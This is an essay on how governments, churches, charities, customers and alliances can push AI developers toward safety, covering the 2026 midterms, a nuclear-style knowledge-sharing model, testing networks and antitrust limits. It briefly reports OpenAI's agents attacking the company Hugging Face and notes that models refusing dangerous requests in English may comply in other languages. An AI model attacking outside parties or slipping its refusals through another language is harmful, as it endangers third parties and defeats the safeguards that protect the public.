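The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups favouring safety did well.

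That last result could matter more than the polls. Politicians now have less reason to fear that the industry's money will defeat them, even if AI itself changed few votes. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the elections haven't yet changed any developer's legal duties.

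Voters' concerns could also lead to laws that do little for safety. A rule about who pays for a data centre's electricity would address a common complaint without making AI models any safer. Anger at the whole industry, like a boycott of every AI company, doesn't favour the safer companies. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing a law that penalises only unsafe conduct, but they would need evidence and technical advice from testers and academics.

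### Churches and charities

The main thing religious bodies can withhold from a developer is their approval. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

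The Pope's involvement cost AI safety funders nothing, because the Church already regards speaking about human dignity as part of its work. It may make the subject respectable for Catholic universities, hospitals and politicians who had thought of AI as a technical matter. So far, no developer is known to have altered a model or delayed a release because of it. The Pope's remark about institutions suggests that he doesn't expect teaching to be enough.

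Charities can also pay other outsiders to take part. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the workshop that produced Balabanova and colleagues' model of commentators. The paper has 18 authors, including mathematicians and computer scientists, from ten university departments and research institutes. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge the same funding, which they call a mini-grant.

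Two papers and a group of researchers who kept working together are a good result for a small grant. But Han had been studying AI races since at least 2019, so the workshop brought newcomers into an existing programme rather than starting one. Several of the researchers also had public research funding, which probably did more than the grant to keep them working on the subject.

### Customers who are not the victims

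A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to relying on customers and investors, because they profit when AI improves quickly. Weil's complaint about safety certificates also applies to them, since the harm often falls on somebody else. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

Better information doesn't solve the problem of harm to other people. Suppose a business can choose between a safe AI system for £100 and an unsafe one for £80, and the unsafe one carries £5 of expected harm to the business and £50 to other people. The unsafe system costs the business £85 in total, so it buys that one even if a newspaper has accurately explained the danger. This choice saves £20 on the price but causes £55 of expected harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues accept this limit. Their model covers harm to the immediate user, such as bad medical advice or leaked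 conversations, but not harm to society, such as biased decisions or political polarisation.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users. If so, customers would have a strong reason of their own to be careful. But the experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues rated the affected public about as vulnerable as users and more vulnerable than developers.

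The objection also assumes that customers care only about themselves, but the ChatGPT boycott suggests that some don't. Most of the people who switched had little reason to think the Pentagon would watch them personally. They gave up a familiar product over a principle, though they might not have done so if Claude, a close substitute, had been much worse or cost five times as much.

When safety is expensive and the harm falls on other people, somebody has to represent them. Courts can do this by making the developer or its customer pay the missing £50. A government can do it as a buyer, by counting harm to its citizens when it compares two systems, and voters can reward it for doing so. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government may prefer the system with fewer limits, so voters would have to follow its choices closely.

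## Alliances and governments without leading AI companies

An insurer, a university or a small country has little influence over a developer by itself, but several together may have more. In 2017, Afanasjeva and colleagues called for stronger incentives and suggested four ways to encourage cooperation: doing safety research openly, offering free and anonymous help with safety, letting alliances admit new members, and letting those members start with low-stakes work.

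Open research makes it cheaper to start safety work, because a newcomer can copy an existing test instead of paying to develop one. The closest thing to this today is probably free software for testing AI models, such as Inspect, from the UK's AISI, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international network of government AI institutes used both in a pilot exercise.

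Anonymous help would remove another obstacle to seeking advice, which is that a question can reveal a secret. A start-up that asks how to stop its model from explaining nerve agents reveals that the model can explain them. The Prague group imagined an "AI safety helpline" whose users would not have to say who they were or what they were working on. Free software and published guides offer some of the same privacy, but users can't ask them questions. Helpline staff would also struggle to tell a worried engineer from someone planning an attack, so they could safely give only advice that no one could use to cause harm.

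If an alliance admits latecomers, they don't need to build a rival one, and each may bring data or skills that the other members lack. The nearest example among governments is the network that tried out Inspect and Moonshot. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these places have no leading AI company.

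Joining an alliance gradually limits what a newcomer can lose if another member is dishonest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer could share its records of AI claims with an alliance. If the other members are honest, the insurer gains £3 million a year from seeing their records. If one is dishonest, that member leaks the insurer's records in the first year, and the insurer loses £8 million and leaves. If the two cases are equally likely, sharing everything at once has an expected value over two years of minus £1 million. If the insurer instead shares a tenth of its records in the first year and the rest in the second, and gains and losses are proportional to the share, it expects to gain £1.25 million. The trial doesn't protect it from a member that behaves honestly in the first year and leaks the full records in the second.

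The network has used this approach. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise in which members tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, which requires no military secrets. Developers have found the approach harder to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models.

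### Benefits for members only

Making an alliance easy to join doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for it. Suppose a set of safety tests costs £1 million a year to maintain, and is worth £40,000 to each of 40 large organisations and £2,000 to each of 400 small ones. If the alliance publishes the tests, all 440 organisations can use them without paying, so it may raise no money. If it charges £25,000 for access, the large organisations cover the cost but the small ones go without, and nobody finds the flaws they would have found.

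The alliance could instead publish the tests and reserve another benefit for members, such as training or a vote on what to test next. If the benefit is worth more than £25,000 to each large organisation and costs little to provide, the alliance covers its costs and everyone gets the tests. American farm organisations used members-only insurance in much the same way. Reserving a vote is better than reserving warnings about dangerous flaws, because a hospital that never receives a warning remains exposed to the flaw.

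The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, reserves safety warnings for its members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six, all of which develop AI. They share safety information under a voluntary arrangement, and very few details of it are public. Keeping warnings private can be justified because criminals could use an unfixed flaw, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the six members choose to pass on.

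| | Frontier Model Forum | Network of government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Institutes from nine countries and the European Union |
| What members keep | Information that the companies share with one another | A say in the network's guidance and joint tests |
| What others can get | Grants for independent research from the Forum's AI Safety Fund | Published guidance, and a place at some meetings |

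A psychologist could apply for the Forum's money or use the network's guidance, but neither body accepts psychologists, insurers or newspapers as members. Both treat outsiders as people to fund or consult. That may be enough for someone who only wants to do research, but it offers little to an insurer that wants to influence what the tests cover.

### What governments without developers can offer

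Language expertise is one of the more useful things such governments can supply. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language, and a developer in San Francisco may not employ anyone who would notice. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's multilingual exercise. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and Australia brought in researchers from its national science agency.

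Some governments also control things developers need. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The pact is meant to provide security from a rival, not to make AI safer, but it shows that a government's place in the supply chain can earn it a part in international negotiations.

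Small markets, like small customers, have more influence if they act together. Ten countries that each bring a developer £8 million in profit could jointly insist on a safety rule that costs it £50 million. If they adopted ten slightly different rules, the developer could face a separate cost for each and might leave all ten countries.

In return, these governments might want access to AI, technical help or a voice in setting standards. A developer's home government could let foreign hospitals and ministries use a model over the internet without revealing how it works. That access is easy to withdraw, so a government takes a risk if it gives up something permanent in exchange.

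### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bigger trade, in which one state stops developing the most powerful AI and another shares its knowledge in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons.

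In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, build up knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which might produce a discovery and might also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense. Until then, each discovery has everyday uses worth *α* per period, which the states split equally if both know the discovery and the leader keeps if only the leader knows it.

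Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tried.

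In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, *α* is 0.9, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one discovery in ten is transformative. Each state doing research causes accidents that lower both sides' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
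| 2 | Accepts the deal | Would share | No race |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, but at a gap of three or more, the leader has little fear of losing. If the leader withholds a discovery, it gains 0.45 in every later period, while it would lose only about 0.25 a period from the laggard's accidents, and only until the race ends. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

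Lower stakes can make the deal impossible. If the loser's loss is only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because losing would harm it too little to make the deal worthwhile.

The outcome also depends on the value of everyday AI. If it is low, a state that is far behind gives up on its own, so the leader doesn't need to share anything. If it is very high, both states race regardless of the gap between them. In between, a leader may share even with a state that is far behind, provided accidents are harmful enough that the leader wants that state to stop experimenting.

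This is discouraging for most governments without leading developers. They are far behind, and in the model, the only leverage anyone that far behind has is the risk that they might cause an accident. A country that couldn't build a dangerous system lacks even that leverage, so it would have to offer things the model leaves out, such as chips, markets or testers.

A leader that pays the laggard to stay out of the race may not keep paying. The gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer race, and the leader would then have no reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In some cases in the model, though, payments work and sharing knowledge doesn't.

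The deal can survive some secrecy. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents, which would reveal the research, are likely or damaging. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the two can agree that the leader will share one discovery every few periods. That deal could still collapse by bad luck, because the leader may run out of discoveries to share and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

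Stafford and Trager leave out spending on safety and consider only the interests of the two states. They acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on research might be better for humanity than any deal between the two states.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of offering countries something in return for giving up a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including some that were close to being able to build them, objected that they would be giving something up for nothing. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final version committed its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. About 40 countries could build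 nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

The treaty is only part of the reason countries refrained from building nuclear weapons, since many also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Stafford and Trager cite a historian who denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint.

The evidence on whether sharing spreads dangerous capabilities is mixed. Some studies found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons and eventually get them, though states already interested in weapons may have been more likely to ask for help. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, and later research found that the prospect of civilian help persuaded some states to join. Help therefore seems safer when states must accept inspections to get it than when it is given without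 conditions.

AI would be harder than nuclear technology to divide into peaceful and dangerous parts. A nuclear power station and a bomb need different equipment, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them, so a government that receives the model gets both capabilities.

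### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues ask more narrowly what kinds of technical safety research rival states could share without much danger. Their Oxford study, which Trager co-wrote, considers whether working together might advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
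|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance; inspectors might see sensitive hardware |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend a standard to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner could use it to build something harmful |
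| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else, as in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another from the air but limits how sharp the pictures can be. Developing verification tools in public and rewarding people who find hidden flaws would make sabotage harder.

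Joint evaluations are riskier because a good test often brings out a model's best performance, and a rival could learn how to do the same with its own systems. For example, evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests for false or biased answers and the basic software for running tests carry less of this risk.

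These are the judgements of 22 experts, not experimental results. The experts rated the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later work. None listed a Chinese institution as their affiliation, so the study can't show what Chinese officials would consider safe to share.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, has much wider backing, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It came out of a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. The lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, and senior researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Other contributors work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Huawei and several government institutes.

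Singapore has no leading AI developer and threatens neither the United States nor China, which probably made it easier to bring Americans and Chinese together. But agreement on what to study doesn't commit anyone to fund the research or use the results. The contributors noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

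### The network of government institutes

The government network has chosen to work on evaluations, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. The risk is reduced because China isn't a member and the multilingual exercise avoided the most sensitive topics.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

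In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide explains how to choose a test, get a model to perform as well as it can, and keep results comparable. It is for third-party evaluators, so a small testing firm in Nairobi can follow the same method as AISI without becoming a member. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are harder to test because they take actions instead of only answering questions.

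The guide covers less than some people had hoped. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested that the members also agree on what a developer's safety framework should contain and what information to share with one another. A common testing method is useful, but it doesn't establish what result is good enough or what should happen to a model that fails.

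### Competition law

Governments can agree on standards openly, but competing companies have to be more careful. American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the overall effect on competition. Jointly testing models for safety carries relatively little legal risk. An agreement to pause development carries much more, because it restricts what the companies offer their customers.

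Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies. Suppose a joint testing programme would save a developer £5 million, but its lawyers estimate a 2% chance of £1 billion in damages. The expected loss is £20 million, so the developer stays out. If official guidance lowered their estimate to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to £2 million and the programme would be worth joining.

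In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from smaller competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

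Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on a specific plan. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred regulation, arguing that developers had already shown that their own incentives don't lead to safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

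Guidance on specific plans seems better than a broad exemption from competition law, which would also cover agreements that have little to do with safety. Competition law is less of an obstacle for many outsiders than for developers. For example, a university, a hospital and a charity that publish their test results together don't compete to sell AI. An alliance led by outsiders could therefore do much of the testing and standard-setting while developers wait for guidance. It couldn't arrange a pause, which would need either the developers' agreement or a law.

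### Do larger alliances agree on less?

If every member has a veto, the least willing one sets the standard. Suppose the maximum hours of testing each country would require for a new model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. On average, two countries would agree on 33 hours, and ten would agree on 9.

The larger group might still do more testing in total. If each country tests one model for the agreed time, two countries do 67 hours between them and ten do 91. But if only two of the ten have leading developers, the most dangerous models get 18 hours instead of 67. An alliance could avoid this by setting a strict standard for countries with leading developers and a lighter one for the others, which could choose to move up later. This would be a form of the gradual entry that the Prague group suggested.

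Large projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. The government network has only ten members, but their aims still differ. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, but according to AISI they haven't settled how.

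Adding China would make agreement even harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving apart mid-year, although their leaders discussed AI at the White House in September. But without China, the network can't set a standard that covers all the leading developers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception to the rule that more members means a weaker agreement. When only the superpowers were negotiating, they discussed how to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and eventually give up existing weapons came after other countries joined the talks. The superpowers accepted these obligations, at least on paper, because they wanted those countries to sign.
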